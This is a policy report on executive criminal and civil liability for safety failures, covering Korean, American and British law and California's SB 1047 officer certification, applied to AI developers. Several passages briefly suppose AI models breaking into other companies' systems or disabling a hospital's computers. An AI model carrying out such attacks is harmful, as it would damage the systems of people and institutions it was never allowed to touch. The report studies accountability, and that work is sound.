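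| Year | Deaths on the older count | Deaths on the newer count |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,383 | Not available |
| 2018 | 971 | Not available |
| 2019 | 855 | Not available |
| 2020 | 882 | Not available |
| 2021 | 828 | Not available |
| 2022 | Not given | 644 |
| 2023 | Not given | 598 |

The apparent drop in deaths from 828 to 644 in the Act's first year comes from comparing figures that were counted differently. Edaily reported in June 2026 that more than 800 people were still dying each year. That figure apparently uses the older count, which would mean that deaths have changed little since 2021.

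By the newer count, deaths fell by 7.1% in 2023. They fell by 11.8% in the first half of 2026, to 253, the largest fall since that series began (Yang (2026), in *Industrial Accident Deaths Fall to 253 in First Half*). But the older count fell by 12% in 2019, before the Act existed, and then rose again. The ministry also declined to credit the Act for the fall in 2023.

The results by company size also make a strong effect seem unlikely. The National Assembly Research Service found no significant fall in deaths except at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, most of which were exempt for the first two years. Extending the Act to them in 2024 may have helped, or something else may have made them safer. The union confederation calculated that workplaces with fewer than 50 employees accounted for 76% of accident deaths between 2013 and 2022, so the first phase largely exempted the workplaces where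 most deaths occurred.

People who want tougher enforcement blame the courts and investigators. Lee Gwan-hu, who directs the Research Service, criticized slow investigations and low penalties, and called for sentencing guidelines. The Korea Employers Federation blames unclear duties and disputes over causation, and wants parliament to revise the Act, Asia Business Daily reported. Some business critics add that a law aimed at managers cannot prevent workers' mistakes, according to Daeryun. That argument does not fit Aricell, where better management could have kept a suspect batch of batteries out of the workshop. The death counts cannot settle the wider dispute, because we would expect a weak effect from either a bad law or a good one that officials barely enforced.

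The staggered start dates allow a better test than comparing deaths before and after 2022. Researchers can take the change in death rates at companies with at least 50 employees and subtract the change at smaller, exempt companies over the same two years. The result estimates the Act's effect if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

That assumption is doubtful. Large companies had to protect contractors' workers from the start, so the Act already covered many employees of exempt firms. Those firms also knew the Act would apply to them in 2024 and could prepare early. Both problems would tend to hide an effect. The comparison also ends before most investigations had produced a verdict, so it would mainly measure how executives reacted to the threat of prison before they learned that judges would rarely impose prison sentences.

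## When does American law punish an executive who did not know of the danger?

American courts can convict an executive who did not know of a danger if the company broke certain public-welfare laws, chiefly those on food and medicines, and the executive had the power to prevent the violation. Lawyers call this the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Prosecutors have to prove less under it than under South Korea's law, which requires both a breach of the executive's own duty and serious harm. Federal criminal law on workplace safety is much narrower. Directors and officers also owe their company a civil duty to oversee its main risks, but they are liable only if they acted in bad faith.

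### Guilt by position

The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, with shipping misbranded and adulterated drugs. The jury could not reach a verdict on the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody claimed that he knew about the shipments.

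In United States v. Dotterweich (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a drug company president's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that the public could not protect itself from bad drugs, so Congress had chosen to put the hardship on people who at least had a chance to find out about them. He refused to define which employees had a "responsible relation" to the danger, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy dissented, arguing that guilt is personal and that Congress had not clearly said it wanted to punish officers who knew nothing.

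In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine to John Park, the president of a much larger company. Acme Markets had about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to Park about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. The FDA found similar conditions in the Baltimore warehouse in late 1971 and wrote to him again. When inspectors returned to Baltimore in March 1972, the warehouse was cleaner, but rodents had still contaminated some of the food.

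Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He testified that he had assigned sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After the second letter, a vice-president had told him that the Baltimore manager was already investigating, and Park did not believe he could have done anything more constructive. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to three. It held that a prosecutor must show that the executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. His job title alone is not enough, but the prosecutor does not have to prove that he knew of the violation or took part in it.

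An executive can argue in defence that he was "powerless" to prevent the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The defence is narrow. The Court remarked that even if nobody could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, Park might still have been able to keep 16 warehouses clean. He also could not easily rely on having delegated the work, because the Philadelphia letter had warned him that his system was failing and largely the same people handled sanitation in Baltimore.

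So Park was not entirely ignorant, and it is debatable whether the doctrine dispenses with fault. Justice Stewart, who dissented, thought the majority had described a negligence standard. He agreed with it but objected that the trial judge had, in effect, told the jurors to find Park guilty if they thought he was guilty. In 1948, the Senate had voted to require proof of wilfulness or gross negligence, but House and Senate negotiators removed the requirement.

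A first offence without intent to defraud carries up to a year in prison, and a second can carry up to three. Neither requires proof of knowledge.

### Prison for the egg executives

In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether judges could imprison executives under this doctrine. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010, about 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella in an outbreak that officials traced to the company's eggs. FDA inspectors found live rodents among the hens and manure piled to the rafters of one building.

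The DeCosters knew a good deal about the conditions. Some tests of the hens and barns were positive for salmonella in 2006, and positive results became more frequent over the next four years. Before July 2010, the company had tested its eggs only once, after an outbreak at a restaurant it supplied, and that test was negative. The DeCosters had hired the consultants who helped them eliminate salmonella at their Maine farms, but did not effectively carry out the same measures in Iowa. The trial judge also found that they knew employees had deceived and bribed government inspectors.

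Austin and Peter DeCoster of Quality Egg did not know that the eggs they were selling were contaminated. The government accepted that it had found nobody at the company who knew. Both men pleaded guilty as responsible corporate officers, and the judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

On appeal they argued that the Constitution forbids prison for an offence that requires no guilty knowledge. The three judges each wrote an opinion:

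- Judge Murphy upheld the sentences. She wrote that the law punished the DeCosters for their own failure to prevent the violation, and that they had been negligent. A short sentence for a misdemeanour was constitutional even though the offence did not require a guilty mind.
- Judge Gruender agreed with the result, but only because the DeCosters had been negligent. He thought that imprisoning executives solely for what their subordinates did would raise serious constitutional concerns, and he read *Park* as requiring negligence.
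- Judge Beam dissented. He considered the DeCosters' conduct almost wholly blameless and thought that prison without a guilty mind was unconstitutional. He pointed out that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison, and that the rule requiring salmonella precautions took effect only in July 2010.

The decision therefore gives little support for imprisoning an executive who took reasonable care. Both judges in the majority found negligence, and the record supports them, since four years of positive results gave the DeCosters ample reason to test more eggs. A lawyer who had helped write a brief supporting the DeCosters told Bloomberg BNA that food executives would welcome the view that prison requires actual blameworthiness. But Judge Murphy did not make negligence a condition of guilt, so a prosecutor in another part of the country could still argue that it is not required.

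### The Upper Big Branch mine

Federal prosecutors have a harder task when the victims are a company's own workers. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, breaking a safety standard is a crime only if the employer did so wilfully and an employee died. The maximum prison term for a first offence is six months. The "employer" is usually the company, which makes it harder to charge an executive.

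A separate statute for mines makes it a misdemeanour for an operator to wilfully break a mandatory safety standard, even if nobody dies. Prosecutors used it against Don Blankenship, the chief executive of Massey Energy, after an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010.

Unlike the DeCosters, Blankenship had detailed knowledge of the violations. According to the Fourth Circuit's *US v. Donald Blankenship* (2017), inspectors identified 549 violations at the mine in 2009. Many involved poor ventilation and a build-up of combustible material, both of which contributed to the explosion. Blankenship received daily reports of the violations, and a senior safety official warned him about the risks. Blankenship told the man in charge of the mine that paying fines cost less than obeying the safety laws, and had him reopen a section that lacked a legal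 return airway.

Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to violate mine safety laws and to defraud the safety regulator, making false statements to the financial regulator, and committing securities fraud. After a six-week trial, the jury convicted him only of conspiring to break the safety laws. It did not have to decide whether he had caused the explosion. The judge imposed the maximum sentence of one year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

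Blankenship argued on appeal that the judge should not have let the jury convict him for reckless disregard of the rules, but the Fourth Circuit held that recklessness could count as wilfulness under this statute. He later learned that the government had withheld interview notes and internal emails, some of which showed inspectors' hostility towards him. In 2021 the same court found no reasonable probability that the documents would have changed the verdict, according to Justia's *United States v. Blankenship* (2021).

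Blankenship's offence carried the same maximum prison term as the DeCosters', although his required at least recklessness and theirs did not require knowledge. The amount of harm each industry can do does not easily justify the equal maximums. Congress had set much longer sentences for lying to investors about safety than for wilfully running an unsafe mine, but the jury acquitted Blankenship of the felony charges, which concerned what investors and regulators had been told.

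### The civil duty to oversee the company

Directors and officers also owe their company a duty of oversight. The leading cases come from Delaware, where many large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated. A shareholder can enforce this duty through a derivative suit, a claim brought on the company's behalf.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) arose from a listeria outbreak at the ice cream maker Blue Bell. Three people died in 2015, and the company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its staff. It then ran short of cash and had to accept an investment that diluted existing shareholders' stakes.

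A shareholder of a company that made only ice cream alleged that managers had received ten positive listeria tests in 2014, while the board heard only that an outside sanitation audit had gone well. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule that managers must report problems. The lower court dismissed the claim because the company did have some monitoring, and it thought the shareholder was complaining only that the monitoring had not worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that food safety was central to the company's business and that a board acts in bad faith if it makes no effort to set up its own reporting system. The ruling let the case continue but did not find the directors liable.

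In 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of these cases, let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors. Two of the company's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people, and shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

The money recovered in these suits normally goes to the company, because the directors owed their duty to the company. Shareholders benefit only indirectly, and people injured by the product must bring their own claims, as some families have done against AI companies and their executives. Delaware law generally prevents a company from reimbursing directors for damages they owe it, but lets it buy insurance that covers those damages, so directors often pay little or nothing themselves.

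The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023) extended the duty of oversight to officers. Shareholders accused the head of human resources, David Fairhurst, of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and of harassing employees himself. The court held that officers must look for warning signs within their own areas and report them upwards. An officer who receives credible information that the company is breaking the law cannot ignore it because it falls outside their area. On this reasoning, an AI company's head of security would have to report evidence that its models were breaking into other companies' systems.

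Five weeks later the court dismissed the whole case, including the claim against Fairhurst. A company's board normally decides whether the company should sue, and the shareholders had not asked it to. They could skip that step only by showing that the board could not consider the request impartially, and they failed to do so. The dismissal raised doubts about how much weight the earlier ruling carries, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit on Demand Futility Grounds* (2023). In *Marchand*, the shareholder needed to cast doubt on the impartiality of eight directors. The lower court counted seven, and the Delaware Supreme Court added a former finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family.

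A board that sues can recover a large sum. In a separate case, McDonald's former chief executive returned $105 million to the company (Goodwin, 2023).

Even if a shareholder clears that hurdle, bad faith is difficult to prove. The shareholder must show that directors or officers consciously made no real effort to set up a reporting system, or consciously ignored warnings. Carelessness is not enough, and neither is gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) repeats a well-known description of such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". The McDonald's directors defeated such a claim because they had responded to reports of harassment, and a good-faith effort is sufficient even if it fails, as Paul, Weiss'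 *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Against Directors* explains.

Tony Gibson, the port chief executive convicted in New Zealand, would almost certainly have won under Delaware's standard, because he made a real effort, even though it fell short of what was reasonable. That duty gives boards a reason to receive safety reports, but much less reason to act on them well.

### Should liability by position extend to AI?

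The responsible corporate officer doctrine already applies to some uses of AI. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, expects prosecutors to use the doctrine when food and drug companies rely on AI and break the law. Executives at those companies could then be prosecuted. The doctrine would not reach the AI system's developer unless the developer had also committed an offence it covers. No general federal statute makes it a crime to release a dangerous AI model.

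The case for creating such an offence closely resembles Frankfurter's reasoning in *Dotterweich*. A hospital cannot inspect an AI model that might attack its computers, just as a shopper cannot test an egg for salmonella, but the developer's executives can order tests or delay a release. The doctrine would also cover cases where knowledge is scattered among employees. In the earlier example of a model that disabled a hospital's systems, no employee knew enough to be guilty of a computer crime. Liability by position would depend on who had the power to prevent the attack, so executives would gain nothing by staying uninformed.

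Punishing the company might be enough if, as a Tech Policy Press article argues, a corporate conviction already affects officers' careers and reputations. But Massey's fines had little effect on Blankenship, who regarded them as a cost of doing business.

Justice Murphy made the main objection, that people should not be criminals because of something they neither did nor knew about. The Supreme Court answered in *Park* that executives voluntarily accept authority over businesses that affect public health, and the public may expect great vigilance from them in return. This answer is persuasive for a chief executive who is well paid to control the release of a model, but weaker for a middle manager with little say over the decision. *Park* partly protects such managers by requiring that a defendant have power as well as a title.

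To accept a role knowingly, an executive must also know what the law demands. A supermarket president knows without expert advice that rats should not be in a food warehouse. Developers and regulators agree much less on how much testing an AI model needs before it is safe enough to release.

A legislator could reduce this problem by defining the offence narrowly. Suppose it were a crime to test a model's hacking abilities on a network connected to the internet. A regulator writes to a chief executive about a breach at one laboratory, and inspectors later find the same fault at another. This closely resembles Park's situation, and a fine would seem fair.

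Making it an offence to release a model that later causes serious harm would be far harsher. Developers cannot reliably predict everything a model will do, but an executive could always have prevented the harm by not releasing it, so the defence of being powerless would almost never succeed. Judge Gruender's requirement of negligence would protect an executive who had the model tested carefully and acted on the results, but a court could still convict one who had never asked for the tests.

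## How do regulators make named managers answerable in advance?

A regulator can make a company name in writing, in advance, the manager responsible for each important job, and then penalise any manager who does not take reasonable steps to do that job properly. Under the American responsible corporate officer doctrine, by contrast, a court works out after a violation who had the power to prevent it. The most developed named-manager regime is Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which covers financial firms.

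### How the British regime works

The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions. It wanted regulators to pursue individuals, because "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". The regime took effect for banks in March 2016, for insurers in December 2018, and for most other financial firms in December 2019.

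Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how financial firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) explains how firms assign responsibility. The rules list senior roles, such as chief executive, head of finance and chair of the risk committee. Some duties come with the role, so a head of operations always answers for the firm's internal operations and technology. Firms must also assign a list of "prescribed responsibilities", including the firm's culture, whistleblowing arrangements and use of outside suppliers, among their senior managers. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the firm keeps a map showing how these fit together.

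A regulator must approve senior managers before they take up their posts. It considers their honesty, competence and financial soundness. In the year to September 2020 the PRA received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146. It had never formally rejected anyone, but firms can withdraw a candidate before the decision, and they withdrew 98 that year.

Once in post, a senior manager must take reasonable steps to see that their part of the business is under effective control and follows the rules. They may delegate work, but must take reasonable care in doing so. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine the manager responsible for the area where it happened, but only if it proves that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013 put the burden of proof on bankers, but Parliament reversed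 this in 2016, before regulators had used the power.

The "certification" in the regime's name applies to less senior staff who could still do serious damage. Their employer must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. This is unrelated to an officer's signed certification that the company complies with the law.

### The technology chief at TSB

In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, for relying too heavily on a supplier's assurance. While he held that post, TSB, which had about 5.2 million customers, was moving from the computer systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, the technology arm of TSB's Spanish owner, Sabadell, would build and run the platform. Abarca had headed SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB in 2015, and his responsibilities at TSB included managing the migration and overseeing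 SABIS.

The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) records that SABIS depended on 85 subcontractors, and that in October 2017 a report to TSB's board raised the concern that the bank still did not understand the risks in SABIS's service. The same month, Abarca and other executives reported problems with services that TSB had already moved, some caused by defects that testing had missed. Despite these warnings, Abarca did not make sure that TSB formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job.

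TSB planned the main move for the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, after which it would be practically impossible to go back. On 5 April, SABIS wrote to Abarca that it was confident the platform would be ready, although a few tests were unfinished. It had asked its four most important subcontractors for confirmation only the day before, and one had not yet replied. All but one of the assurances had caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

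On 17 April Abarca signed a statement telling the board that SABIS was prepared. He wrote of SABIS's confirmation, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He had not asked for an updated letter or checked whether SABIS had questioned what its subcontractors told it. The board's papers did not include the letter, so the directors relied on Abarca's single paragraph.

The customer data moved successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, and all 550 branches had problems. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took about eight months to resolve it fully.

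The PRA penalised Abarca for vouching for SABIS without testing its assurance. It thought he should have found out which preparations SABIS and its subcontractors had completed, and whether SABIS was managing those subcontractors properly. The PRA set his fine at £116,600, or 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then reduced it to £81,620 because he settled. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million.

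Abarca had accepted the job in writing, so the PRA did not have to work out which executive should have dealt with the problem. The case is less useful as a guide to how much checking is enough, because he settled and no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning. He had also shown some caution, as he played a key part in postponing the move from November 2017. The immediate causes of the failure were faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the PRA did not have to prove that tougher questions would have uncovered them.

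The fine equalled five to six weeks of Abarca's pay and came five years after the migration. Other executives may worry more about the public finding against him than about the money. Under a similar regime, a regulator could penalise an AI developer's head of security for passing on a cloud provider's assurance without checking it.

### What the 2020 evaluation found

To evaluate the regime, the PRA surveyed 140 of the firms it supervises, and 120 replied. Among the senior managers who answered, 94% said the regime had improved behaviour in the industry, as did 96% of the teams that administered it. Most of the managers (83%) also reported improvements in their own working practices and those of close colleagues. Half the firms thought the regime had made the industry more risk-averse.

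The PRA acknowledged that a regulator should be cautious about survey answers from the firms it regulates. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* pointed out that the sample covered less than 10% of the firms the PRA supervised. The choice of respondents is a bigger problem, because the survey went to the senior manager in charge of implementing the regime at each firm, who had an obvious reason to tell the PRA that it was working.

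Other evidence in the evaluation is less favourable. In a separate survey of bank and building society staff, 66% agreed in 2019 that their leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, up from 58% in 2016, a modest improvement that the regime may not have caused. Firms reported nearly 400 events between 2014 and 2018 that led them to cut someone's variable pay, but the PRA could not tell whether the regime had made such cuts larger or more frequent. In four and a half years, firms notified the PRA of only 16 cases of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking its conduct rules, although there were about 7,850 senior posts. The low number could mean that managers behaved well or that firms were reluctant to discipline them, and none of these figures measures whether banks became safer.

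Formal enforcement has been rare. The PRA opened investigations into 26 individuals between January 2016 and late 2020, and most of the completed cases concerned breaches of older rules. MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years of SMCR* reports that the FCA closed 11 of its 34 investigations without action and imposed one fine. The consultancy that obtained those figures doubted the regime's effectiveness, given that it covered almost 50,000 firms, though about 48,000 of them had joined less than a year earlier, leaving little time to investigate them. Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* reports that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers by April 2022.

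The PRA sees the regime mainly as a tool for everyday supervision. After meetings with a firm, PRA supervisors increasingly ask which senior manager will deal with a particular risk, and about 70% of them said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. If it works mostly in this way, a small number of fines doesn't prove that it has failed, but its success is harder for outsiders to judge because these exchanges are private.

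### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the government and both regulators proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden while keeping individual accountability. Some changes needed no legislation. The FCA made most of its own changes on 24 April 2026, including those to criminal record checks and the rule on temporary cover for senior managers, according to its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026).

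The larger changes require an Act of Parliament. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out the government's plan to take the annual certification of less senior staff out of statute. The government also plans to give the regulators power to allow firms to fill some senior posts by notifying the regulator, without waiting for approval. People appointed this way would have the same duties as other senior managers. The detailed requirements for statements of responsibilities would move from statute into the regulators' rules.

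The government introduced the bill in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026, as Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports. It reached the Commons in September and was still there in late November, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

On 22 October the regulators began consulting on the rules they would make under the new law. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects firms to save £229.9 million a year, about 53% of what the regime costs them. The FCA plans to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them into force later that year.

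The case for ending annual certification is fairly strong. Large firms told the Treasury that they carried out thousands of assessments a year and that the certificate had become a formality. The change would save those firms money, but a yearly form probably has little effect on senior executives' decisions.

Replacing approval with notification is riskier. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports lawyers' warnings that unsuitable people could be appointed, and the FCA accepts that it may have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Firms withdrew 98 applications in 2019–20, which suggests that approval may deter some poor appointments even though the PRA formally rejects nobody. However, firms also withdraw candidates for other reasons.

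### Three other designs

Under air operations rules that Britain inherited from the European Union, an airline must appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that all its activities are financed and carried out to the required standard. This avoids naming a safety chief who knows about a hazard but cannot pay to remove it. South Korea's Supreme Court took a similar approach to safety chiefs in the Aricell case. The air operations rules attach no special penalty to the accountable manager's role, and the regulator's main sanction is to restrict or withdraw the airline's certificate.

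In England, the law defines who is accountable for safety in high-rise housing. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act 2022 after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. It applies to residential buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The "accountable person" is whoever owns the shared parts of the building or has a legal duty to repair them. If there are several, the one responsible for the structure and exterior is the principal accountable person and must register the building. Each accountable person must assess the risks of spreading fire and structural failure in their part of the building, and take all reasonable steps to prevent both.

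The accountable person is often a company, so the role may not identify an individual. The original bill also required a building safety manager, but the government dropped that post in 2022 because of concern about the cost to leaseholders. An accountable company commits an offence if its breach puts people at significant risk of death or serious injury. Its directors can also be guilty, on the same terms as under section 37.

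The Online Safety Act 2023 addresses a much narrower problem, companies withholding or falsifying information that the regulator demands. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from an online service and require the company to name a senior manager who can ensure it complies. If the company then commits an offence by ignoring the demand or knowingly giving false information, the named manager is also guilty if they failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. A manager who gives Ofcom an accurate account of a dangerous service commits no offence under this provision. Officers can also be liable for some failures to protect children, but only if the company disobeys a formal decision by Ofcom and the officer consented, connived or was neglectful.

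| Regime | Who chooses the person | What power the person must have | What triggers personal liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers in finance | The firm, usually with a regulator's approval | Senior responsibility for the assigned area | Failing to take reasonable steps in that area |
| Accountable manager in aviation | The airline | Authority to finance and carry out all its activities properly | The role has no special penalty |
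| Accountable person for high-rise housing | The law, according to who owns or must repair the building | Ownership of the shared parts or a duty to repair them | A breach that creates a significant risk of death or serious injury. If the accountable person is a company, its directors are liable for consent, connivance or neglect |
| Senior manager under the Online Safety Act | The company, when Ofcom requires it | A position from which to ensure that the company answers Ofcom | An information offence by the company that the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent |

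A company that chooses its own named person may pick someone with too little power. The financial regime limits this risk by requiring that the person be approved, and the aviation rules limit it by requiring that the person control the money. The housing rule prevents an owner from handing the role to a junior employee, but it depends on physical property and would be hard to copy for a product such as software. The Online Safety Act's offence is probably the easiest to prove, because a court can compare what Ofcom asked for with what it received, but the offence does little to make the service safer.

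### Do the others relax?

Once one person is responsible for a risk, colleagues may pay less attention to it. The TSB case partly supports this worry. Every member of its executive committee signed a statement that their own department was ready for the move, and the statements were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. The other executives and the board left SABIS's readiness to him. If the directors had read SABIS's letter, they might have noticed that some tests were unfinished.

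But people also relax when responsibility is shared, and the parliamentary commission thought this had happened at the banks before 2008. Most firms in the PRA's survey said that individual responsibilities complemented those of the board, although a few reported some tension. Some directors had feared that boards would split into two tiers, with senior managers under the regime in one and the remaining members in the other. The PRA saw no sign of this, but its survey is weak evidence here too, because a complacent board might not know it was complacent.

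A better safeguard is to leave everyone else's duties in place. The financial regime partly does this, since directors keep their ordinary company-law duties and the firm can still be fined. The due diligence duty in Australia and New Zealand goes further, because every officer owes it personally. A legislator could combine the two by requiring one named person to manage a risk and the other officers to check that the arrangement works. As in *Gibson*, the other officers could rely on the named person only when reasonable.

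Boards can also ask for the evidence behind an assurance. TSB could easily have attached SABIS's letter to Abarca's statement, but this would have helped only if someone had read the letter, and the memorandum recommending the move was already 972 pages long. That memorandum included opinions from TSB's risk and audit teams, and outside consultants had produced more than 40 reports on the project, yet the bank still went ahead before it was ready.

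## What did California's SB 1047 ask senior officers to certify, and what became of it?

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required a senior officer of an AI developer to sign a yearly statement that the company had followed the bill's safety rules. For several months, drafts required the officer to sign under penalty of perjury, a crime that can lead to prison. The bill's author removed that penalty in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Unlike a named-manager regime, which holds managers responsible for how they ran their part of the business, certification holds an officer responsible for the truth of a signed statement.

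### How the clause changed

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and some others of similar ability. Later versions covered only models that also cost more than $100 million to train, or large modifications of such models. The bill targeted "hazardous capabilities", such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties or carry out cyberattacks that do $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure.

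The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A developer that made this determination had to explain its reasons to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, in "a certification under penalty of perjury".

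A developer that could not make this determination had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write and follow a safety protocol. It also had to send the division "an annual certification of compliance" signed by "the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer". The clause requiring this certificate did not mention perjury. At this stage, the penalty of perjury applied to the claim that a model was safe, but the clause did not specify who had to sign that claim.

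By 8 April the California Legislature had added protection for good-faith errors. A developer that wrongly made a positive safety determination would still count as complying if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. A version of the bill from later that month, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and required the annual certificate to also be made under penalty of perjury.

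The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as amended on 5 June, lowered the standard for the exemption. The developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, which under the amended text did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), proposed to abolish the exemption but keep the annual certificate, which every developer of a covered model in commercial or public use would then have to send.

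| Text of 2024 | Exemption from most duties | Yearly document signed by a senior officer | Where perjury applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February | "Positive safety determination" | "Certification of compliance" | The developer's safety determination |
| Later in April | "Limited duty exemption" | "Certification under penalty of perjury" | The exemption and the yearly document |
| After the June committee changes | None | Certification under penalty of perjury | The yearly document |
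| Final version, August | None | "Statement of compliance" | Nowhere |

Calvin explained the last change on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The bill would create no new criminal liability. Developers would send statements of compliance to California's Attorney General, and existing law on giving false documents to a public agency would apply. Wiener also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence claims.

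The final bill still required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign the compliance statement. The statement had to describe how that officer had verified compliance, including the materials reviewed, the testing that supported the statement, and any outsiders relied on. The first statement would have been due within 30 days of the model's release. From 2026, an independent auditor would also have checked compliance every year, including whether the senior staff responsible for it had enough power to do the job.

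These additions were useful. Under the final version of SB 1047, an officer in the position of Carlos Abarca, TSB's former technology chief, would have had to disclose that he based his statement on a supplier's letter.

The final bill specified no penalty for an officer who signed a false statement. An auditor who intentionally or recklessly broke the audit rules could be fined, but the main civil penalty applied to the developer, and only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, that penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later one, 30%. If the computing power cost $200 million, the maximums would be $20 million and $60 million.

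Both houses passed the bill at the end of August. The dispute over perjury was already moot by the time Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, he objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

### What counts as perjury in California

A person commits perjury by wilfully stating as true, under oath or penalty of perjury, a material matter that they know to be false, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*. A matter is material if it is likely to influence the decision being made. Justia's *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)*, the standard jury instruction, requires the prosecutor to prove each of these points. One witness's testimony is not enough on its own to prove that the statement was false. If a researcher testified that the chief technology officer had lied about a test, the prosecutor would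 need other evidence as well, such as the test log.

A separate section of the code, also published by FindLaw, widens the crime of perjury by treating "an unqualified statement of that which one does not know to be true" as equivalent to a known falsehood. In *People v. Bass* (1959), published by Justia, a California appeal court read this section together with the definition of perjury. The defendant said he had relied on what was written on a prescription form. The court replied that he had at least spoken rashly and recklessly about something he did not know to be true, which might well be perjury.

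This does not make every mistake a crime. In *People v. Hagen* (1998), as quoted by the legal research service Alexi, the California Supreme Court explained that the defendant must be aware that they do not know the statement is true, and must intend others to take it as true. Someone who sincerely believes a statement on good grounds does not meet that test, but someone who knows they have not checked and writes as if they had may well meet it.

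### Could developers have gone to prison for failing to foresee misuse?

The industry group Chamber of Progress claimed in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that developers would have to imagine every harmful use of their model by any user of any app built on it, and could face a perjury charge if they failed. It noted that California punishes perjury with up to four years in prison.

The group also quoted an example by Dean Ball, a policy researcher, in which a hacker who writes poor English asks a model for a professional-sounding email, then uses it to steal passwords from a wastewater plant. Ball suggested the state might investigate the model's developer for perjury, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because a bank robber drove a Mustang.

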